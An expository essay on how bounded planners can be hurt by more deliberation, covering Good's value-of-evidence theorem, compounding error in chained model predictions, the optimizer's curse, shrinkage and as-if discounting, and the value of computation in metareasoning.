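# When More Thinking Fails a Bounded Planner: Chained Predictions, Stopping, and Predicting Oneself

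## What more thinking can and cannot do for a planner with limited computation

A bounded planner is an agent that chooses sequences of actions with limited time, memory or computation. Every person is one, and so is any program that has to choose before a deadline. Thinking longer often helps such a planner choose better, but it can also lead to a worse choice than its first guess, or to no choice at all. Statisticians, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have each studied parts of this problem, largely in separate literatures.

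A woman has a doctor's appointment at ten in the next town. She can drive, or she can take the 8:40 train, catch a bus outside the station and, if the bus is late, walk the last mile. Anything she could do at a given moment, such as boarding the train, is an action. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it may branch, as the train plan does at the bus stop. To compare plans, decision theorists give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability and add up the products. The sum is the plan's expected utility. If arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late 0, and she gives the train plan a 70 percent chance of getting her there on time, its expected utility is 0.7.

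Deliberation is computation that an agent does before acting in order to choose better, without new observations from the world. The traveller deliberates when she works out in the kitchen whether eight minutes are enough to get from the platform to the bus, whereas looking up the timetable is observation. She also has to predict her own choices. The train plan is worth 0.7 only if she will set off on foot when the bus fails to come, and she may instead keep deciding to wait another five minutes. A self-prediction is an agent's belief about what it will itself choose, now or later.

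Even this small plan runs into three difficulties. Her forecast of reaching the doctor depends on a forecast about the bus, which depends on a forecast about the train, so a mistake about the train makes the later forecasts unreliable. Working out whether she has thought enough takes more thinking, and the train leaves at 8:40 whether or not she has finished. The plan also depends on a choice at the bus stop that she has not made yet.

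### Good's theorem

The best general argument for thinking before acting is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and further evidence. Ayer asked why a bettor should use the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

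Good's answer was that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, by the agent's own estimate beforehand, and raises it whenever the result might change the choice. Ramsey had already proved a version of this in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was first published in 1990.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent must pick one of several acts, and a free test has several possible results. For each act j and each result k, let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is k. An agent that acts at once has to pick one act to cover all the results, so the most it can expect is

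maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that looks before choosing can pick a different act for each result, and it can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

Looking before acting cannot have a lower expected value than acting at once. The patient agent can still choose the hasty agent's act under every result, and replaces it only where another act does better. The expectation of a maximum is therefore at least the maximum of the expectations, and the two are equal only when one act is best whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this step to a government that picks the best tax regime for each American state separately, so that total income cannot be lower than under the best uniform regime.

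A small example shows the size of the gain. A statement H is true with probability 0.6. Option A yields 1 if H is true, and option B yields 1 if H is false. An agent that acts at once chooses A, with an expected value of 0.6. The agent could instead run a test first, without reducing what either option yields. The test is right 80 percent of the time, whether H is true or false, and a positive result counts in favour of H. The entries below are the values of f.

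| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Choose B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The best fixed row is A, with 0.60. The best entry in each column is 0.48 for a positive result and 0.32 for a negative one, which sum to 0.80. The test is therefore worth 0.20, all of it from negative results, because after a positive result the agent takes A, as it would have without the test.

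A test with an expected gain can still leave the agent worse off. In 12 percent of cases, H is true but the test comes out negative, and the agent gives up a payoff it would have had by acting at once. In 32 percent, it gains a payoff it would have missed. The theorem concerns the balance between such cases as the agent estimates it in advance.

This last restriction matters. Suppose the agent believes the test is right 80 percent of the time, but it is right only half the time. The agent follows the test expecting 0.8 and gets 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 it would have had without any test. It loses because half the results are negative, and each negative result moves it from an option that wins 60 percent of the time to one that wins 40 percent.

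Good's proof still holds, because the agent's own estimate did go up, but that estimate was wrong. A weak test alone would not cause the loss, since an agent that knew the test was a coin flip would ignore it and keep its 0.6. A moderate mistake about the test's accuracy also does no harm here. Following a test that is right with probability q yields q, so an agent that believes the test is 80 percent accurate still comes out ahead if the true figure is 70 percent. The agent loses when it believes the accuracy is above 0.6, and so follows the test, but the true accuracy is below 0.6.

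### From observing to thinking

Good's note is about observations, and deliberation by definition brings in none, but Good himself suggested how to extend the argument to deliberation. Ayer's question, strictly, was why an agent should use evidence it already has, and Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. He later wrote of "dynamic probabilities", meaning degrees of belief that can change through thought alone. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, describes a driver choosing between two highways. If he must choose at once, he chooses more or less at random. Given a minute, he can recall which road had construction work and how heavy the traffic tends to be on that day of the week. All of this was already in his memory, but it didn't influence his choice until he asked himself about it.

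The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, showed how little the theorem requires when an agent thinks instead of observing. It isn't necessary to specify what sort of event will change the agent's beliefs, which could be a calculation or a sudden insight. The agent must satisfy what Skyrms calls condition M: given that its later probability for a statement will be some number, its present probability for that statement must be that same number. Its present probability therefore equals the weighted average of the possible later ones. In the example above, a positive result has probability 0.56 and raises the probability of H to about 0.86, while a negative result has probability 0.44 and lowers it to about 0.27. The weighted average is 0.6, where the agent began.

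Ulysses violates condition M before he sails past the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he does not now treat that future opinion as evidence that they are, so he has himself tied to the mast. Skyrms also concludes that a planner who adopts a way of thinking designed to produce good news can no longer count on the theorem.

### What the theorem takes for granted

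Good's argument works only if the agent loses nothing by thinking. Ahmed and Salow list money, time and opportunity as possible losses, including the opportunities an agent loses through constant dithering. Thinking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, but checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

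The assumption that thinking takes no time is false for a bounded planner. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Computational Limits*, observes that there is little use in taking ten minutes to derive what was the best thing to do ten minutes ago. If thinking took no time, a planner would lose nothing by continuing, and would need to stop only because it has to act at some point. Because thinking does take time, a further computation is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than the delay harms the outcome. The difference is the value of computation, and estimating it also takes thinking, which makes it hard to decide when to stop.

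Wheeler reports Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves a hidden cost of this kind. This fits the late planner well, but it fits the agent with the coin-flip test badly, since that agent had no such cost and still lost.

That agent failed on another assumption, that it models its own thinking correctly, and chained predictions make this assumption harder to meet. Suppose the woman's forecast has four links, each right 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, and one wrong link ruins the forecast. The forecast is then right about 52 percent of the time. If she trusts it about as much as she would trust any single link, she makes the same mistake as the agent that expects 80 percent accuracy and gets 50 percent. She could look just as far ahead without harm if she discounted the forecast properly, because errors in a long chain of reasoning do harm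 when the planner fails to allow for them. Not every lapse is serious, though. Icard notes that programs that learn to estimate the value of their own computations routinely break the averaging condition, but their estimates are typically close enough to improve performance.

The proof also assumes that the agent will use the test result well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. A free test can leave him worse off, so he will decline it if he knows this about himself.

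Using a result well may even require knowing exactly what the result was, and Ahmed and Salow's counterexample relies on this. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd and another that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a 50 percent chance of winning, so it buys neither. After it looks, two of the three remaining positions always have the wrong parity, so it is 67 percent confident of the wrong answer and buys the losing bet. The agent can foresee this, so it should refuse to look.

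The case is disputable. Perhaps people can always tell what their evidence is, so the agent could work out the middle position and win. Or perhaps a glance would leave the agent with most of its confidence on the middle position, which would make looking worthwhile. Ahmed and Salow argue more modestly that a supposed platitude should not depend on the answers to such questions.

This assumption about good use of results matters especially when a planner predicts her own behavior, because her later self must act on the conclusions of a plan with several steps. The woman may correctly conclude that she should walk if the bus is late, and then not walk. If she overestimates her resolve, the extra thought that added this branch has made her plan worse than driving.

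A planner can also run into trouble by predicting her own actions too well. *Embedded Agency*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that an agent that is certain it will not take an action gives that action probability zero. The probability that the planner arrives on time given that she walks is the probability that she walks and arrives on time, divided by the probability that she walks. If she is certain that she will not walk, she has to divide by zero, so she cannot compute what walking would be worth in the usual way.

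The last condition is that nobody reacts to the agent's thinking. Icard mentions that in games a player can be worse off with more information if the others know that she has it. The same is true of an agent whose opponents can predict what it will conclude. Even a planner with no opponents can react to her own predictions. Once the woman decides that she can always walk the last mile, she may stop worrying about the bus and take a later train, which changes the trip she was predicting.

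### Worse decisions and endless deliberation

The failures so far led to worse actions, but deliberation can also fail by never producing an action, even when every step is sound. Skyrms describes an agent that always has more free information available and can always postpone its choice. By Good's theorem, it should take each new piece of information before choosing, so it never acts.

To illustrate the gap, suppose the agent in the earlier example has an unlimited supply of free tests that are each 80 percent accurate, with independent errors. One test raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, two raise it to about 0.83 and three to about 0.90. The expected payoff approaches 1 as the agent takes more tests, and another test always looks worthwhile. An agent that follows the rule "take another test whenever it helps" therefore never stops testing and collects 0.

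Skyrms calls the mistake a kind of fallacy of composition. Good's theorem compares choosing now with looking once and then choosing. It supports each further look but not a policy of always looking again, because that policy never reaches a choice.

Deliberation can also go in circles without any new information. In Skyrms's example, a demon predicts which of two boxes a person will take and puts money in the other, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. The person first leans towards B. That is evidence that the money is in A, so she leans towards A, which is evidence that the money is in B. Each revision is a reasonable response to her latest prediction of her own choice, but if she always revises this way, she never settles.

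Skyrms counts a failure to decide as a loss, equal to the difference between what the agent's first choice would have brought and what it gets for making no choice. By this measure, endless deliberation is a very bad decision. But the agent will find this loss only if it evaluates its whole way of deliberating in advance, not if it asks at each moment whether one more step would help.

The remedies also differ. Skyrms suggests a time limit, with a default choice for an agent that is still undecided when it expires. This guarantees an action, but it doesn't help a planner that is 80 percent confident in a forecast no more accurate than a coin flip. That planner has no trouble deciding in time, and it averages 0.5 with or without a deadline.

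## Mathematical models of errors in chained predictions

The traveller's forecast had four predictions, and many plans have far more. If a chain contains n predictions, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a single prediction fails one time in twenty, but a chain of 20 is right only 36 percent of the time, and a chain of 50 only 8 percent. For a chain of 20 to be right 90 percent of the time, each prediction would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

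These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose all 20 predictions come from one timetable, which has a 0.95 probability of being current and is otherwise wrong throughout. Then the whole chain is right 95 percent of the time. If instead no two predictions can be wrong together, the chances of error add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chain always contains a mistake. So if a planner knows only that each step is 95 percent reliable, the chain's reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent.

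Errors can also cancel. The formula counts the whole chain as wrong if any link is wrong, but a train that runs ten minutes late still meets a bus that runs ten minutes late. If each of 20 stages adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the total error has a standard deviation of about 22 minutes (5 × √20), whereas 20 errors of 5 minutes in the same direction would add up to 100 minutes.

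Correcting errors helps even more. If the planner corrects four out of five errors before they affect the next step, the effective error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the 20-step chain succeeds 82 percent of the time.

### Predictions that become inputs

A planner that simulates the future uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an error at one step carries into the following steps. Whether it grows or shrinks depends on the process being predicted. After 20 steps, an initial error is about 38 times as large if each step multiplies it by 1.2, but only about 1 percent of it remains if each step multiplies it by 0.8. Similarly, a mistake about where a marble starts in a bowl soon stops mattering, because the marble ends up at the bottom wherever it is released. If the marble starts on a ridge, a tiny mistake can lead the planner to predict the wrong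 valley.

The standard mathematical setting for such questions is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state or action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) specifies how accurate a model must be for a planner to rely on the model's predictions about a policy.

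Let M be the true process, with N states and average rewards between 0 and R_max, and let M̂ be the planner's model of it. The model is an α-approximation if every average reward and every transition probability in it is within α of the true one. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The value V(π, i) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in state i and follows policy π, and V̂(π, i) is the same quantity computed in the model. Finally, ε is the error the planner will tolerate, T is a number of steps after which the remaining rewards contribute at most ε, and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. The lemma states that if

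α ≤ c · (ε / (N·T·G))²

for a suitable constant c, then |V̂(π, i) − V(π, i)| ≤ ε for every policy and every starting state.

The proof sets aside paths that include a very improbable transition, because together they contribute little. On every other path, the model's probability for each step is within a factor of 1 ± Δ of the true one, for some small Δ, so its probability for the whole path is within a factor of (1 ± Δ)^T. The lemma is useful for learning algorithms because the required accuracy rises only polynomially with the horizon. That rise can still be steep, since G can be as large as T·R_max, and doubling the horizon can therefore cut the permitted α to a sixteenth.

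Later versions ask for less. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give one for a task of H steps without discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1. Here ε_R is the largest error in any expected reward. The other quantity, ε_T, is the largest error in any set of next-state probabilities, added up over all the next states, so that ε_T/2 is the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place. The usual argument gives

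|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

The first term grows in proportion to the horizon, because a wrong reward affects only its own step. The second grows with the square of the horizon, because the model can misplace probability at each of the H steps, and each misplacement can affect all the rewards that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast for discounted problems, where 1/(1 − γ) serves as the effective horizon.

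Lobel and Parr noticed that this argument overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track what the two forecasts still have in common. After t steps, the true distribution over states and the predicted one overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which is the pⁿ calculation again. Adding up the rewards at risk when ε_R is zero gives a smaller bound,

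|V − V̂| ≤ H − (2/ε_T)·(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ).

With ε_T = 0.1, the overlap shrinks by at most 5 percent per step, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Steps | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.97 | 10 |
| 20 | 9.50 | 7.17 | 20 |
| 100 | 247.50 | 80.12 | 100 |

Growth is close to quadratic at first and then slows towards linear, because a forecast that is already worthless cannot get worse. For the discounted version, Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, which shows that nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In this case, the true process has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The model is almost right, but it includes a probability of ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a second state that has no reward and no exit.

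Imitating an expert raises a similar problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. One mistake can lead it into situations the expert never met, where its training gives no guidance and it may get every later step wrong. The paper proves that the learner's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as εT².

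Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then reduced this with feedback in a 2011 paper. The learner acts, the expert marks the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those examples too. If a single mistake adds only a limited loss once the right actions resume, the total loss grows in proportion to T. Feedback cannot guarantee this on a cliff path, where one wrong step is final.

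### Planning less far ahead

If distant forecasts are mostly error, a planner might do better to ignore them, even when distant rewards matter to it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that this can be true even with unlimited computation. Their planner estimates a model from data, treats it as true and computes the exact optimal policy for it. The task sets the discount factor used to evaluate that policy, γ_eval, but the planner may use a smaller one, γ, while it plans.

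It is easier to read their bound with horizons in place of discount factors. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon and h_eval = 1/(1 − γ_eval) the true one. If the planner has seen n outcomes of every action in every state and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

R_max·(h_eval − h) + 2·R_max·h²·√(log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and Π the number of policies that could turn out to be best at the chosen γ. The first term is the price of ignoring later rewards and falls as h rises. The second is the price of believing a faulty model, and rises with the square of h. More data shrinks only the second term, so a planner with more data can afford to look further ahead.

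Π also rises with the horizon. A planner that considers only the immediate reward has one possible best policy, whatever its model predicts. Jiang and colleagues proved that at long enough horizons the number is at least A to the power S − 2. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. More policies give the planner more chances to pick one that looks good only because of accidents in its data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is why a complicated curve can pass through every data point and still predict the next one badly.

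The experimental results matched the theory. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99 (a horizon of 100 steps), and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. On average, the best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed at or below about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps. They could also choose a good horizon without knowing the true process by building a model from part of the data and testing its policies on the rest.

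A horizon of three steps out of 100 is surprisingly short, and the random problems probably exaggerate the result. Each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so an agent could reach almost any state within a few moves, and an early choice had little lasting effect. An agent with such a short horizon would do badly on a problem with a distant goal and no rewards along the way. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies which features of the rewards and dynamics keep the loss from short horizons small when the model is accurate.

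Another experiment in the 2015 paper comes closer to deliberation, because the planner had an accurate model and lacked only the computation to use it fully. The planner used UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, in a task where a rover looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Planning deeper spread the same number of simulations over many more possible futures, so the estimates for each were rougher.

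### The optimizer's curse

The simulation lemma covers every policy, but a planner chooses the one that looks best in its model. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing this way makes the chosen option's estimate too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the planner's estimates of them are unbiased with independent, normally distributed noise. The plan with the highest estimate is probably one whose noise was favourable. With two plans, the highest estimate exceeds the plan's true value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise. The excess is 1.54 standard deviations with 10 plans, and the same calculation gives 2.51 with 100.

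The bias can arise even when the plans differ in true value and the noise is not normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that compares the plan that looks best with the plan that is best. The plan that looks best has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the other plan's does. Because the estimates are fair, this excess averages zero for the plan that is best, so it averages at least zero for the plan that looks best.

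Real differences between the plans weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. They had reported that with three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the planner should expect a disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a simulation error and replaced it with 0.54. In this case, the planner picks the truly best plan 73 percent of the time. Errors shared by all the plans also weaken the curse. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, it overestimates the value of every plan for drilling there, and the mistake gives no plan an advantage over the others.

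The optimizer's curse means that the chosen plan tends to turn out worse than estimated, but it can still be the right choice. When all the estimates are equally noisy and the planner knows nothing else about the plans, it should still choose the one that looks best. The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others, as estimates of long plans tend to be. Suppose a short plan is certain to be worth 0.5 and every long plan is really worth 0, but the planner's estimates of long plans are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that considers no long plans gets 0.5. If it evaluates one, it wrongly prefers the long plan 31 percent of the time and gets about 0.35 on average. The average falls with each additional long plan it evaluates, reaching about 0.01 after ten, because at least one of the ten almost always looks better than the short plan.

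The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 plans. A planner that looks further ahead therefore has more estimates to choose from, and those estimates are also noisier.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a plan's value and to combine it with what the planner believed beforehand. Suppose the planner knows that plans of this kind have values spread around an average μ with variance σ_u², and its estimate s of one plan has noise with variance σ_ε². If both are normally distributed, the best guess of the plan's value is

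μ + D·(s − μ), where D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε²/σ_u²).

This formula weights the prior average and the estimate by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the estimate is perfect, D = 1 and the planner uses it unchanged. If the estimate's noise has the same variance as the plans' values, D = ½ and the planner moves the estimate halfway back to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the long plans in the example varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, D would be 0.2, and a long plan would need an estimate above 2.5 to beat the certain 0.5.

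If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate for the chosen plan is no longer too high on average. Ben-Haim objects that the planner may have no good way to get a prior, which is a fair concern when a plan resembles nothing tried before. He proposes working out how wrong the estimates could be before each plan became unacceptable, and choosing the plan that tolerates the most error. This method needs no prior, but the planner must decide what counts as acceptable.

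### Why a patient planner may seem impatient

Shrinkage has an odd effect on choices over time. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that values a reward next year as much as the same reward today, but has to imagine future rewards to estimate them. Its estimates are right on average, but noisier for more distant rewards.

Suppose the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay t, as it would if every period added an independent disturbance of the same size. Write it as σ_ε²·t, so that σ_ε² is now the noise added per period. Putting this into the shrinkage formula gives

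D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt), with α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

The estimates the agent might form average out to the true value u, so its adjusted estimate averages μ + D(t)·(u − μ), or D(t)·u if μ is zero. An observer would see the agent multiply future rewards by a factor that falls with delay, and would conclude that it cares less about the future. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting. D(t) is the hyperbolic discount function that economists already used to describe impatient people.

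With α = 0.1 per day, a reward 10 days away counts for half its value on average, and one 30 days away for a quarter. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 100 and a reward of 140 that comes 10 days later. When the smaller reward is 30 days away, the agent's estimates average 25 and 28, and it tends to prefer the larger one. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the estimates average 100 and 70, and it tends to take the smaller one. The agent would not want to commit itself in advance to the larger reward, as someone worried about weak will might, because it expects its later estimates to be better informed than its present ones.

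Unlike ordinary impatience, this explanation implies that people should become more patient when they know a subject well or have more time to think. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract task on a screen, but discounted very little when the same choice took the form of foraging. They expect both poor foresight and true time preference to contribute to impatience. The direction of the effect depends on the prior. An agent with μ = 0 will underrate both distant prizes and distant disasters.

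This agent and the short-horizon planner follow similar policies. Both give distant forecasts less weight because those forecasts are unreliable, and both should look further ahead as their forecasts improve.

### Replanning and longer jumps

A planner can also keep its chains short. It can plan 20 steps, carry out only the first few, observe the result, and plan again. If each step is predicted with 95 percent reliability, a five-step forecast is correct throughout 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a 20-step forecast, and the planner can correct its errors after the next observation. Feedback gave the imitator the same advantage. The improvement comes from added observations rather than from more deliberation, and replanning cannot undo an irreversible first step that the planner chose because of a bad long-range forecast.

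Another approach is to predict several steps ahead in one jump, so that the model uses its own output as input less often. Four jumps of five steps can replace a chain of 20 single steps. If single steps are independent and each is right 95 percent of the time, five in a row are all right about 77 percent of the time, so a jump must be right more often than that to reduce the error. Predicting a jump also requires an assumption about what the agent will do in the meantime, so the planner must either commit to five actions in advance or predict its own choices.

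A planner can look further ahead from some states than from others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and uses a longer horizon where the model is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, this planner learned more efficiently than the model-based and model-free baselines.

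*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that since Lobel and Parr's result shows the general bound cannot be tightened, further gains must come from what the model learns to predict accurately. It proposes a minimax objective, which fits the model to make its worst error as small as possible. Where the errors occur also matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the simulation lemma in which the model's error is averaged over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, so errors elsewhere do not affect that bound.

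### Worst cases and typical losses

All these bounds are upper limits on loss, so a bound that grows with the horizon does not show that the loss itself grows. In a process like the marble in the bowl, a long forecast can be nearly as accurate as a short one.

The bounds can also be far too high to be informative. In Jiang and colleagues' largest data sets, the planner saw each action in each state about 25 times on average. At that sample size, with a planning discount factor of 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, their first bound permits a loss of roughly 10,000 times the maximum reward. No policy in that problem can lose more than 100 times the maximum reward, and the average losses they plotted were below 5. The bound correctly predicted that an intermediate horizon would be best, but it was too loose to be useful for estimating how much a planner would lose by choosing another.

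A wrong forecast need not lead to a wrong choice. Lobel and Parr show that a planner that adopts the best policy in its model loses at most twice the largest error in its value forecasts, and it may lose nothing. In their worst case, the forecast over 20 steps can be off by more than 7 out of 20, but the agent has no decision to make, so the error does not reduce its reward.

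## Mathematical models of when to stop thinking

A planner that trusts its distant forecasts too much can lose utility even with unlimited time. Most planners also lose something by waiting, so they can think for too long even when every minute of thought improves their answer.

Computer scientists study this problem with anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and improve it for as long as they run. An anytime route planner would show a passable route at once and keep looking for shorter ones. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses a graph to illustrate the trade-off between better answers and delay. One curve shows how much the agent's best answer so far would be worth if the agent could still act on it at time zero. This value rises with time, but the penalty for waiting also rises, in a straight line. The value the agent actually gets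 is the first amount minus the second, and it peaks at about 2.5 units of time. After 4.3 units, the agent does worse than if it had acted on its first guess.

Suppose a first guess is worth 0, a perfect answer is worth 10, and each minute of thought closes half the remaining gap. The first four minutes add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. If each minute of delay subtracts 1, the agent should stop after three minutes, with a net value of 5.75, because the fourth minute loses more than it adds. After ten minutes the answer is almost perfect, but the delay has subtracted 10, so the net value is slightly below 0 and the agent would have been better off with its first guess.

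In real problems, according to the textbook, quality usually improves in jumps, and the penalty for waiting often depends on deadlines the agent may not know. An agent can keep quality from falling by storing its best answer so far, but only if it can tell which answer is best. A planner subject to the optimizer's curse may replace a good stored plan with a worse one that looks better.

Zilberstein (1994) argues in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* that it is often undesirable for robots to look for the optimal action in every situation, because deliberation itself degrades performance.

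### The value of computation

The idea of weighing the benefit of more thinking against the resources it uses is almost as old as Good's theorem about free observations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace it in *Selecting Computations* to J. E. Matheson and Good, who independently proposed in 1968 that an agent could choose its computations by how much it expects them to improve its decision. Good wanted to use this idea to control a chess program's search.

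Russell and Wefald developed the idea into a general theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. Their definition of the value of computation, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) restate it in *Learning to select computations*, looks beyond the next computation to everything the agent might do after it. Let U(b) be the expected utility of the action that looks best to an agent with beliefs b. Suppose the agent runs computation c and then continues in the best possible way, until it stops with beliefs b′ after paying a total cost K. The value of computation is

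VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − E[K].

The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop when no computation has a positive value.

A computation can have positive value only if it might lead the agent to change its mind. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, imagines a chess player who thinks moving a pawn is probably her best move and bringing out a bishop is the best alternative. Analysing the pawn move further helps her only if it could turn out worse than the bishop move, and analysing the bishop move further helps only if it could turn out better. The value of analysing a move also depends on how much thinking she can do afterwards. If her clock is running down, she may reasonably ignore a complicated move that she would not have time to finish analysing.

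### Deliberation as a decision process

Hay and colleagues treat deliberation as a Markov decision process, called a metalevel process. Its states are the beliefs the agent could hold, given the results of its computations so far. In each state, the agent can run another computation or stop. Running a computation subtracts c from the agent's reward and updates its beliefs based on the result. Each possible result occurs with the probability the agent assigns to it. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected utility of the option that looks best. A policy's value is therefore the expected utility of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations.

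Earlier work often treated each choice of a method as a separate problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that planning is different, because the value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on whether the agent later explores others.

A cost per computation is enough to stop the agent that kept taking free tests and never acted. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most

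(E[maxᵢ Uᵢ] − maxᵢ μᵢ) / c,

where Uᵢ is the true utility of option i and μᵢ is the agent's current estimate of it. The top line is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning every option's true utility before choosing. The best policy is at least as good as stopping at once, and its final choice cannot be better on average than one made with perfect information, so its average spending cannot exceed the difference. The agent with the tests expected 0.6 without testing and would have got 1 with perfect information. If each test costs 0.01, its best policy takes at most 40 tests on average. Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy stops with probability one.

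The limit applies to the average, and a particular run can be much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, both rates being equally likely. The agent can learn about the second option by simulating it. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each failure halves them, so a success and a failure cancel out. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the best policy is to continue at least until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. An agent whose results keep alternating could continue for any number of simulations, although the probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length.

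Such an agent can spend more on a decision than the decision was worth without ever making a mistake. It cannot recover what it has spent, and after a thousand results that cancel out, it faces the same choice as at the beginning.

### Looking one computation ahead

To find the best policy, an agent has to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. Hay and colleagues describe a rule that takes less computation, called the myopic policy, which treats each computation as if it were the last. The agent runs a computation if the immediate benefit would outweigh the time and effort it takes, and stops if no single computation meets that test. The policy has a serious flaw, which is that it can stop too early when several computations would be worth running together but none is worth running alone.

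Suppose option A pays 0.5 for certain, and option B pays 1 if two facts both hold and nothing otherwise. The facts are independent, each has even odds, and checking either one costs c. Without any checks, B is worth 0.25, so the agent would choose A. If it checks one fact and finds it false, B is worth nothing. If the fact is true, B is worth 0.5, which is no better than A. A single check never improves the choice, so the one-step rule stops immediately and the agent gets 0.5.

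An agent that is ready to make both checks does better. It checks one fact, and checks the other only if the first holds. With probability 0.25 both facts hold and the agent gets 1 instead of 0.5, which adds 0.125 on average. It always makes the first check and makes the second half the time, which subtracts 1.5c on average. The plan's expected gain is therefore 0.125 − 1.5c, which is positive whenever c is below about 0.083.

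Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager with the same problem. A tornado is approaching, and she can run noisy simulations of the damage before deciding which cities to evacuate. Because failing to evacuate a city could be disastrous, one reassuring simulation may not be enough to call off an evacuation, although two or more might be. If she looks only one simulation ahead, she may order the evacuation without running any.

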